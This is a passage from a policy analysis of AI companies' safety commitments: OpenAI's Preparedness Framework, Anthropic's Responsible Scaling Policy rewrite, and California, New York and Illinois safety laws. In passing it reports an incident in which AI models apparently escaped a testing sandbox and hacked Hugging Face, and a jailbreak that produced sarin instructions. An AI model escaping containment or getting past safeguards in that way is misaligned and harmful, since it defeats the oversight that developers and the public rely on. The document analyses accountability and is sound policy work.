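The restrictions delayed training and required more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI probably would not have accepted these burdens if it saw its framework as mere publicity, so the episode is good evidence that it takes the Critical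 threshold seriously.

Two things weaken this evidence a little. First, *Path to Astra* presents the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face breach, so the framework may explain only part of what OpenAI did. Second, the framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI can reply that it hadn't yet found Astra to be Critical, and that a halt lasts only until it has specified suitable safeguards. The September post explains what those safeguards must cover, but the framework's appendix sets out only the High standard, so outsiders have no earlier Critical standard to compare them with. By the time OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it had already restarted the large run and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

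The pause doesn't change the verdict on either question, because it came too late to supply safeguards in February and Astra wasn't one of the July models. It would count in OpenAI's favour on a third question, whether the company slows down when it suspects a model is Critical. The answer to that question is at least "partly kept".

### What better wording would have settled

Careful drafting in April 2025 could have prevented much of the dispute:

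- **"In conjunction with":** The safeguards column could have said "if the model also has long-range autonomy" or "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy".
- **The missing test:** One more sentence could have set the default: "If we cannot rule out long-range autonomy, we will assume that the model has it."
- **"Large-scale internal deployment":** The framework could have given a number of users, and said whether tests and training count.
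- **"Halt further development":** It could have said whether this means the Critical model alone or every model of similar ability.

The phrase "of all severity levels" is harder to define. Taken literally, it excludes a model that can find only the most dangerous flaws, which can't be what OpenAI wanted. Johnston suggested that a model might have to demonstrate a more severe exploit than those used against Hugging Face, such as one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI could have removed that doubt by writing "including the most severe" and naming a published severity scale.

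It still wouldn't have settled whether the July models passed the exploit test. The threshold concerns every exploit the models could have built, but a breach reveals only the ones they used, and they had little need to look for others. A planned test would tell outsiders more, but the framework treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that fails may only have lacked the right tools or instructions.

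"Hardened" and "many" have a similar problem. OpenAI could have listed particular systems, but the list would soon be out of date because their security changes with every update. For Astra, it relied partly on experts who had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. This gives outsiders some idea of what OpenAI now accepts as enough, although two products are not obviously "many". When a threshold needs this kind of judgment, the choice of who will make it is the most useful thing to fix in advance.

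### The clause in December 2026

In February OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework, but gave no date. No newer version seems to have appeared by early December. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements, but still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation". The new document applies to internal deployment only "in some cases". In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

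OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from research through internal use to public release. The section on internal deployment is headed "test alignment, closely monitor behavior", and OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. If the company applies these safeguards to every High model, with or without long-range autonomy, the dispute may matter little in future, although the post only describes current practice and doesn't amend the clause.

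The disputed clause is therefore still unsettled. An asker could try to settle it for the next model by sending OpenAI this question now: "If you cannot rule out that a High model has long-range autonomy, does your framework require misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment?"

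## When criteria set in advance turn out wrong or undecidable

Clearer wording could have settled much of the dispute over OpenAI's framework. The history of Anthropic's safety policy is a more serious objection to setting criteria in advance. In 2023 the company promised to pause under conditions it set out in writing, and in 2026 it withdrew the promise, partly because its own tests couldn't show whether its models had reached the policy's thresholds. Outsiders know much less about a company's models than the company does, so they can expect similar trouble with their own criteria.

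### The promise to pause

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated trigger occurs. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed safety policies of this kind. A developer would say which AI capabilities its current protections could handle, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR thought such policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe but did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

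Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. It matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. The company wrote "we commit to pause", promising to stop building more powerful models, or to hold back their release, if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

The policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to competitors, and this exception widened over time. Williams and Freund compare the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about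 to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic loosened other parts too. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required staff to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve beforehand. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, although it named some thresholds beyond the third level, ASL-3.

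### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It keeps the ASL-3 protections but changes what the company promises to do about more capable models:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Anthropic would have them in place or pause | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone |
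| The company's own plans | Requirements attached to each threshold | A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of public goals, which are "not hard commitments" and which Anthropic grades itself |
| Public account of the risks | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |
| Outside review of that account | Input from outside experts | Compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted |

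A model was "highly capable" if Anthropic concluded that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Redactions were significant if an outside researcher reading the public version couldn't judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. It applies if the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, so the starting level will often determine which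 safeguards Anthropic uses.

### Neither yes nor no

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite, besides a political climate that had turned against regulation. One was a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because someone who can answer questions about a pathogen may still fail to produce it.

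Better evidence took too long to gather. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in which people did actual laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish, so if a criterion requires a year-long trial, the result will apply to a model that is already a year old.

The other reason was that no company could implement some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security that could withstand the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had left its higher levels mostly undefined. It said it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but this would have undermined the policy's intent.

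These are different failures. The biology threshold may have been the right one, but nobody could tell whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic had no realistic way to meet the security standard in time.

### The case against binding commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he accepts that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, but says it can make the right thing harder if they didn't. He also says good commitments are harder to write than he once believed.

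Karnofsky's best evidence in favor of commitments is ASL-3. Protecting a model against jailbreaks requires many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and he believes they wouldn't have managed it without something much like the policy. The goal was ambitious but proved achievable.

The security half of ASL-3 went less well. Some staff thought the standard required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without some of its new controls. Anthropic adopted a narrower scope in its May 2025 amendment. Karnofsky also worries that concentrating on a few prominent measures drew effort away from many small, dull improvements.

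The higher thresholds had a worse effect. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but this pressure is a serious objection to attaching a heavy penalty to a threshold when the company that would be penalized also does the measuring.

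Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would help. If Anthropic paused while the evidence was still ambiguous, he expects that other people would see it as a false alarm and that competitors would take advantage of it. He thinks some future situations might justify pausing alone and has written a private document about them, but he has very little confidence that anyone could define them precisely enough for a commitment.

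He is an employee defending a change he led, so he has an interest in this account. Still, the account includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the confusion over its security standard, and he made the argument publicly and in detail.

### What people relied on

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep the promise, but that it still broke promises people had relied on and should lose some of their trust. He also argues that version 3.0 goes well beyond the old exception for competitors. That exception applied when someone else was already creating the danger. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to reach a dangerous capability.

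Oliver Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Some also told him the company would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka had warned that such protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would have to change the standard.

His main written example is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose prediction about a pause led to Habryka's market. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment to pause, and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

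Hubinger says in his defence that he was only describing the policy's text, not ruling out changes to it. He adds that he had always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation, which now looks extremely unlikely. Habryka replies by comparing the case to a website that assures a user its privacy policy clearly forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The assurance was accurate when given, but the user would be right to feel misled.

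Habryka has the better reading of the exchange, because the critic had asked what Anthropic would do. But Hubinger did answer the complaint as worded, and one exchange can't show what Anthropic's leaders intended. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, disputes that this quotation is a good example but concedes the broader point. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the early versions contained "huge decision-critical ambiguities" and that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism.

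It is less clear how many people relied on the promise. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commenter aysja wrote that people had based career decisions on the promise. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it.

### Promise, breach and merits

Much of the argument runs together three questions: whether Anthropic made a promise, whether it broke it, and whether it was right to change course. Anthropic plainly promised something, since the policy used the word "commit". But it also reserved the right to revise the policy, and people took the promise in at least three ways:

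| What Anthropic promised | Did version 3.0 break it? |
|---|---|
| To follow whichever version of the policy was in force | No |
| To pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, with an exception for competitors | Not by February 2026. By Anthropic's account, its models hadn't yet reached the higher levels, so no pause was due |
| To remain bound by the promise to pause, even when it became inconvenient | Yes |

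The written policy supports the first two readings. The third, which would have mattered most to someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic, rests mostly on what staff said. Anyone who wants to rely on a company's promise should therefore also ask, when the company makes it, whether it can withdraw the promise and how much notice it will give.

The second row also shows that the six verdicts suggested earlier are incomplete. "Not yet triggered" was accurate until February 2026, but after that it would wrongly imply that the promise still stood. Anyone who tracks long-term promises needs a seventh verdict, "withdrawn", recorded with the date and the company's reason.

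The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the change itself was right. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he also says the company should never have published it and should answer for breaking its promise. Williams and Freund see three options and prefer the last: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. Karnofsky adds that waiting until the exception was needed would have left staff with two incompatible plans and taught other companies to scrap promises at the last moment.

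The change also had drawbacks. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Anthropic had good reason to drop a security standard it couldn't reach, but that reason doesn't apply to promises like these, so it had less reason to offer so little that was binding in the standard's place.

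### How Anthropic has graded its goals

The new goals have now been public for long enough to check. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to its roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals it has finished, changed or dropped. By late October, five of the goals set in February had reached an outcome:

| Goal | Target | Anthropic's status | Compared with the wording |
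|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed | It chose two and recorded this on 2 April |
| Report internally on how long to keep customers' data, then set a new goal or announce that there won't be one | 1 April 2026 | Completed | It finished the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that there would be no new goal |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Completed | It recorded this on 8 July, without saying whether it had met the target date |
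| Find jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme together | 1 January 2027 | Completed early | Its automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, but these covered only biological weapons, and the goal also mentioned chemical ones |
| Train and test its Claude models in line with their published "constitution" | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October | Partly kept |

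The fourth goal is a good example of a criterion set in advance. In February Anthropic said it would compare its own findings with those from the bounty programme, and in October it gave numbers for that comparison.

The last goal is more awkward, because "retired" describes what happened to it but not whether Anthropic met it. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about its models' alignment thoroughly and to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution. In October it wrote that it had tested the arguments less extensively than intended. It had stopped running the data check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping the routine check may be a sensible use of staff time, and Anthropic explained it openly.

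In July Anthropic had also "clarified" its deadline for publishing changes to the constitution. The 90 days used to run from an internal update, and now they run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, which may be much later. Under the test for clarifications and alterations, this is a clarification only if no internal update was already overdue, which outsiders can't determine.

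A deadline can easily move, as happened with one of the two security projects. The first phase of a trial of extreme security practices was due on 15 May, but on 5 May Anthropic postponed it to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. The company later reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal.

Anthropic's grades generally follow its original wording fairly closely, and readers can check this because it kept the old text. But most of the evidence still comes from the company's own statements, and Anthropic chose goals it expected it could reach. Meeting them is weak evidence of what it would do if safety required a delay that hurt the company.

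### When is it worth deciding in advance?

Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School studied a similar choice in a 1992 article. He compared *rules*, whose content lawmakers set before people act, with *standards*, whose content a court decides afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to choose the right limit beforehand. A standard takes more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will decide, and each court has to work it out again. Kaplow therefore favoured rules for situations that come up often and standards for rare and varied ones.

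The same calculation works for answer criteria. Suppose careful drafting takes 60 hours and reduces the time to judge each case from 12 hours to 2. Judging n cases then takes 60 + 2n hours in total, compared with 12n hours without criteria set in advance. The totals are equal at 60 / (12 − 2) = 6 cases, and each later case saves ten hours. An asker who puts one question to Anthropic and the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would spend 84 hours instead of 144.

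Criteria that turn out to be undecidable change the result. If the judge spends 2 hours discovering that the criteria don't work and then 12 hours judging from scratch, the break-even point moves:

| Share of cases in which the criteria fail | Average hours per case | Cases needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| A quarter | 5 | About 9 |
| Half | 8 | 15 |
| Three-quarters | 11 | 60 |

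Above five-sixths, drafting the criteria never saves as much work as it takes. The same is true if the criteria go out of date before the sixth case, which is a real danger with tests of AI capabilities.

Kaplow also separated the timing of a decision from its complexity. A rule can be as detailed as anything a court would say later, though people often object that rules are crude. The question about ten working days has notes on payment, hours and versions, and the asker can add more. But nobody can write in details that don't exist yet, such as the results of a laboratory trial of next year's model.

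The main reason to fix criteria, however, is to keep the company from judging its own answer, not to save hours. A legal standard works because a court independent of both sides interprets it. When Anthropic replaced its thresholds with a requirement for good arguments, it kept the job of judging those arguments. In his second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz complains that the company promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. So an asker with a single question may still want to spend the 60 hours if the only alternative is to let the company judge itself.

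### Meeting the letter

Even a decidable criterion can become weaker evidence once companies aim to meet it. Suppose that, before anyone publishes a standard, 80% of companies that take outside testing seriously bring in an independent tester for ten days, compared with 5% of other companies. Someone who thought a company was 50% likely to be serious would raise that estimate to 94% after learning that it had done this. Then an asker publishes ten days as the standard. Now 95% of the serious companies comply, but half of the others also hire someone to run routine checks for ten days. Learning that a company met the standard would now raise the estimate from 50% to only 66%.

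This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative when people make it a target. Karnofsky expects this when the staff who must carry out a safety measure think it unreasonable, because they may then work hard to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He gives no example of Anthropic cheating in this way. The pressure he describes was on the measurement itself. A company can avoid a burdensome safeguard by concluding that its model is just below the threshold, which is harder for outsiders to notice.

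A narrow criterion can mislead even when nobody games it. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka cited a jailbreak that had produced instructions for sarin as evidence that Anthropic's protections were weak. Another commenter pointed out that sarin is a chemical weapon and that, according to a footnote in the announcement, the protections then covered only biological weapons. A member of the team behind the jailbreak agreed that they had missed the footnote. They later got past the biological protections too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. Until then, Anthropic could truthfully say that the sarin jailbreak was outside its standard, but that would hardly have reassured a reader worried about terrorism.

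Askers can make gaming harder by keeping the choice of spot checks secret, as described earlier, or by using several indicators that are hard to satisfy without doing the real work. For outside testing, they could also ask whether the testers chose their own methods and whether the company changed anything in response to the findings. Each extra indicator takes time to write and judge, so adding them makes most sense for questions the asker will reuse.

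### State the purpose

Criteria can include a statement of purpose for the judge to use when the wording doesn't settle a case. For the invented company, it might read, "These criteria are meant to establish whether people outside the company's control had a fair chance to find dangerous behaviour before the public got the model." If a tester ran the same script every day for ten days, the judge could use that statement to decide that this wasn't testing. But the purpose should only fill gaps. The judge must still count eight days of testing as eight, however productive they were, because otherwise the judge could use the purpose to reinterpret everything.

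Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a purpose in this way to settle a case that its definition of automated AI research had left open. AI tools might greatly speed up progress while other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of a dramatic acceleration in which AI improves itself. The reasoning is coherent, but Anthropic resolved its own doubt by choosing the reading that requires less of it. This was the third wording since February, and the company admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

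A purpose also has to be narrow enough to settle the dispute. The 2023 policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, and both sides appeal to that aim. Critics say it required a pause, and Anthropic says that if it paused alone, the most careless developers could end up in the lead.

### Act when the danger can't be ruled out

The simplest way to handle a zone of ambiguity is to decide in advance which way doubt will count, as OpenAI's framework could have done for long-range autonomy. If the company must assume that a model has an ability whenever it can't rule this out, the criteria give a result even when the tests are inconclusive. Anthropic did this when it activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had waited for such evidence, its models would have lacked those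 protections during that time.

The difficulty is that responding to a false alarm imposes a burden without preventing any harm. Suppose inconclusive tests leave a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the harm would be 10 on some scale. A safeguard that prevents the harm and imposes a burden of 1 on the same scale is worthwhile, because it prevents 0.2 × 10 = 2 of harm on average. A pause that imposes a burden of 5 isn't worthwhile until the chance reaches 50%. This suggests using light measures when tests can't rule out danger and requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome ones.

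Many critics would object that the harm is far greater than 10. If it is 1,000, a pause that prevents it is worthwhile even at a 1% chance. Anthropic's side replies that a pause by one company might not prevent the harm, since a competitor could cause it instead. So disagreements about whether a "can't rule out" trigger should lead to a pause are often about how much one company's pause would achieve, which better tests won't settle.

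### Fix the procedure

If nobody can write a good threshold yet, the criteria can still specify who will decide, by when, and what they will have access to, and require them to publish their reasons. Outsiders can easily see whether a company published a Risk Report within six months. Version 3.0 also provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

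A company can follow a procedure and still learn or reveal very little. Karnofsky concedes that the policy's text doesn't force the reports to be good, and hopes that comparisons between companies will create pressure to improve them. An independent judge would help more. But Anthropic must get outside review only when a model is highly capable and its report is heavily redacted, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. Karnofsky defends the late start by saying that suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them.

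Anthropic strengthened this part in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. An asker could now pose a question that is easy to decide: "By 30 June 2027, will an outside reviewer who has seen the unredacted text have published an assessment of at least one Risk Report?"

### Set an expiry date

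An expiry date tells people how long they can rely on a promise. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause under the stated conditions until the end of 2025, it would by its own account have kept the promise, since no pause came due, and nobody would have had reason to think the promise still applied in 2026. Dates also prompt organizations to account for what they did. When the goal about Claude's constitution passed its target date, Anthropic had to say something about it, and within three weeks it admitted what it hadn't done.

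A promise may expire just before keeping it becomes difficult. A company can reduce this risk by announcing at least six months before the expiry date whether it will renew the promise, so that critics have time to respond. When an asker's own criteria reach their expiry date, the asker should review them and keep the old version in force until a new one replaces it.

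## What can make a company answer to the criteria

An outsider's criteria for an answer don't bind the company, which can agree that the question is fair and still not reply. Not replying becomes a problem for the company only when someone with power over it, such as a state attorney general, an investor or a large customer, also wants the answer. That person usually has their own standard for what counts as an answer.

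### State laws on safety frameworks

Some American states now hold AI companies to their own published frameworks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project says in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

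SB 53 also bans companies from making "materially false or misleading statements", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Another firm, Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), explains that for large developers the ban covers statements about complying with the framework. A misleading reply to an accountability question could therefore break the law even if the company had kept its promise. The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception late, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it beside a cut in the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million and is now $1 million per violation. The ban doesn't cover silence, so a cautious lawyer may advise the company to say less.

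A large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version with "a justification for that modification within 30 days", according to the same committee's (2025) description of the bill, and the final law kept this rule. This gives outsiders something like the change log recommended earlier. But the law sets no standard for the justification, so publishing reasons, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause, is roughly all it requires.

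New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says SB 315 will require an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other laws does.

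| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Duty of large developers | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit |
| Who can take a company to court | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
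| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* confirms the point in the third row, that none of the three laws lets private parties sue. A watchdog can still send its criteria and the company's non-answer to the attorney general, who might not act on them.

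### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California doesn't seem to have sought any penalty under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". That describes the first year well. The Midas Project made its accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex publicly in February and did so again in September.

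The September accusation concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May to meet legal requirements. According to Nolan and Forlini, OpenAI says in the framework that it will assess each new model for risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and counted three violations.

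OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that "We invest heavily in evaluating emerging risks". This reply describes effort rather than a result, and it includes no tier. OpenAI also pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it assessed the models, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. Whether OpenAI broke the law may depend on whether it promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them, since it could have assigned them privately. A good question would cover both: "On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, had OpenAI assigned it a loss-of-control tier, and where had it published that tier?"

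The Hugging Face breach exposed a different weakness. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the breach didn't qualify. The July 2025 bill had covered a loss of control that caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property", and the breach might well have met that definition. The final version covers only death or bodily injury, according to Mayer Brown's (2025) summary. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now considers the gap a mistake.

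OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but has since asked California for a stricter law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing. The head of a smaller AI company objected that the extra expense would protect OpenAI from competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be needed anyway.

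### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and send the office a report on each of those models.

The Commission can demand information from companies whether or not they signed, and under the Act it can fine them for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". An evasive reply is thus itself an offence, which goes further than SB 53. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that SB 53 fully covers. The Commission has had the power to fine only since August 2026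 and doesn't seem to have used it yet.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a framework contains 20 precise promises, each with a 5% chance of being broken in a given year. The company should expect one violation a year. If it rewrites ten of the promises to say that it "may consider" the measure, it should expect one violation every two years, without having made anything safer. The fines it avoids are trivial for a company of this size, but it also reduces its risk of the subpoenas and bad publicity that a violation can bring.

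The Midas Project could make its latest accusation only because OpenAI had promised something as definite as a numbered tier. A competitor that promised to "take loss of control seriously" would have given the watchdog nothing to check.

The evidence that companies have responded this way is mixed. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Anthropic's rewrite came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic had begun loosening its policy well before the law passed, and it gave other reasons for the rewrite. Competition could explain the other changes too. OpenAI's tiers are a change in the opposite direction, made after the law took effect.

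Those tiers also support the main counterargument, that regulators can demand precision. OpenAI's four kinds of risk are the same four that the EU code requires signatories to assess, and the code also calls for measurable risk tiers. OpenAI probably adopted its tiers to satisfy the EU code, and a Californian watchdog then used them. If so, one regulator's insistence on detail can make another jurisdiction's law easier to enforce.

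The American states could also require detail. New York's new office can define terms by regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. So far California has chosen flexibility. The July 2025 bill required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail", whereas the final law requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic.

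Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An auditor who follows the usual standards can't accept "may consider" as a criterion and would have to ask the company what the phrase means. But the company pays the auditor and writes the framework, as Facebook did when PwC assessed its privacy programme. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law includes rules on access and on publishing the results, so outsiders should at least be able to see which promises the auditors could test. The first audits, which will be the best evidence on this question, are more than a year away.

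A court could also read ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. Under that rule, OpenAI would have lost the February argument over "in conjunction with". But courts are reluctant to penalise anyone under an unclear rule, so they might read the ambiguity in the company's favour if it faces a fine.

### Preserving records and asking questions

On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the Hugging Face breach. The letter, on the Iowa Attorney General's letterhead, contains a request to preserve 11 categories of material but no questions. The categories include anything about earlier intrusions and any complaints about the safety of OpenAI's tests. The attorneys general warned of "spoliation sanctions", penalties a court can impose for losing or destroying evidence.

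OpenAI could comply fully without telling anyone anything. A question, a preservation demand and a subpoena each require something different:

| | What the company has to do | What counts as failure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, such as a senator's letter | Nothing, unless the senator can compel a reply | Whatever the asker specified | The asker and the public |
| Preservation demand, such as the August letter | Keep the records | Losing or destroying them | A court, if there is a lawsuit |
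| Subpoena | Produce records and written answers by a set date | A late, incomplete or false response | The attorney general, then a court |

Preserving records is still useful, because nobody can check an answer against the criteria if the company has deleted the evidence. An asker without legal powers can ask the company to confirm that it is keeping relevant records, such as its logs of when outside testers used the model.

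The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop the kind of test that led to the breach "unless and until" it showed that it could run such tests "in a controlled and responsible way". They didn't say what would show this, so OpenAI could announce new safeguards and resume testing, and the attorneys general could reject them whatever they were.

Alabama, one of the fifteen states, followed up within three weeks. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) gave OpenAI until 10 a.m. on 14 September to respond to 16 requests, and it avoids several of the problems described in earlier sections:

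- It defines its terms, and identifies OpenAI's blog post about the breach as the version that existed on 6 August, so later edits don't matter.
- If OpenAI has no documents for a request, it must say so.
- If OpenAI withholds a document as legally privileged, it must list the document and explain why.
- Someone at OpenAI must swear that the responses are complete and "in no way misleading".

The last requirement would deter true but misleading statements, because the person who signs is personally exposed. But the subpoena is very broad. Twelve of the requests are for documents or other materials, three ask OpenAI to identify people or systems, and only one asks for a description of its safety measures. None asks whether OpenAI followed its framework. One request, that OpenAI name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing, could even discourage staff from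 speaking up, although the August letter demanded protection for whistleblowers.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's consumer-protection laws, which don't depend on SB 53 or its definition of an incident. California served its own subpoena at the end of September as part of a formal investigation (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and Delaware had served one by early November (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI's responses don't appear to be public. An investigator can compel a much better answer than a journalist could get, but the journalist may have to wait for a lawsuit or a settlement to read it.

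### Statements to investors

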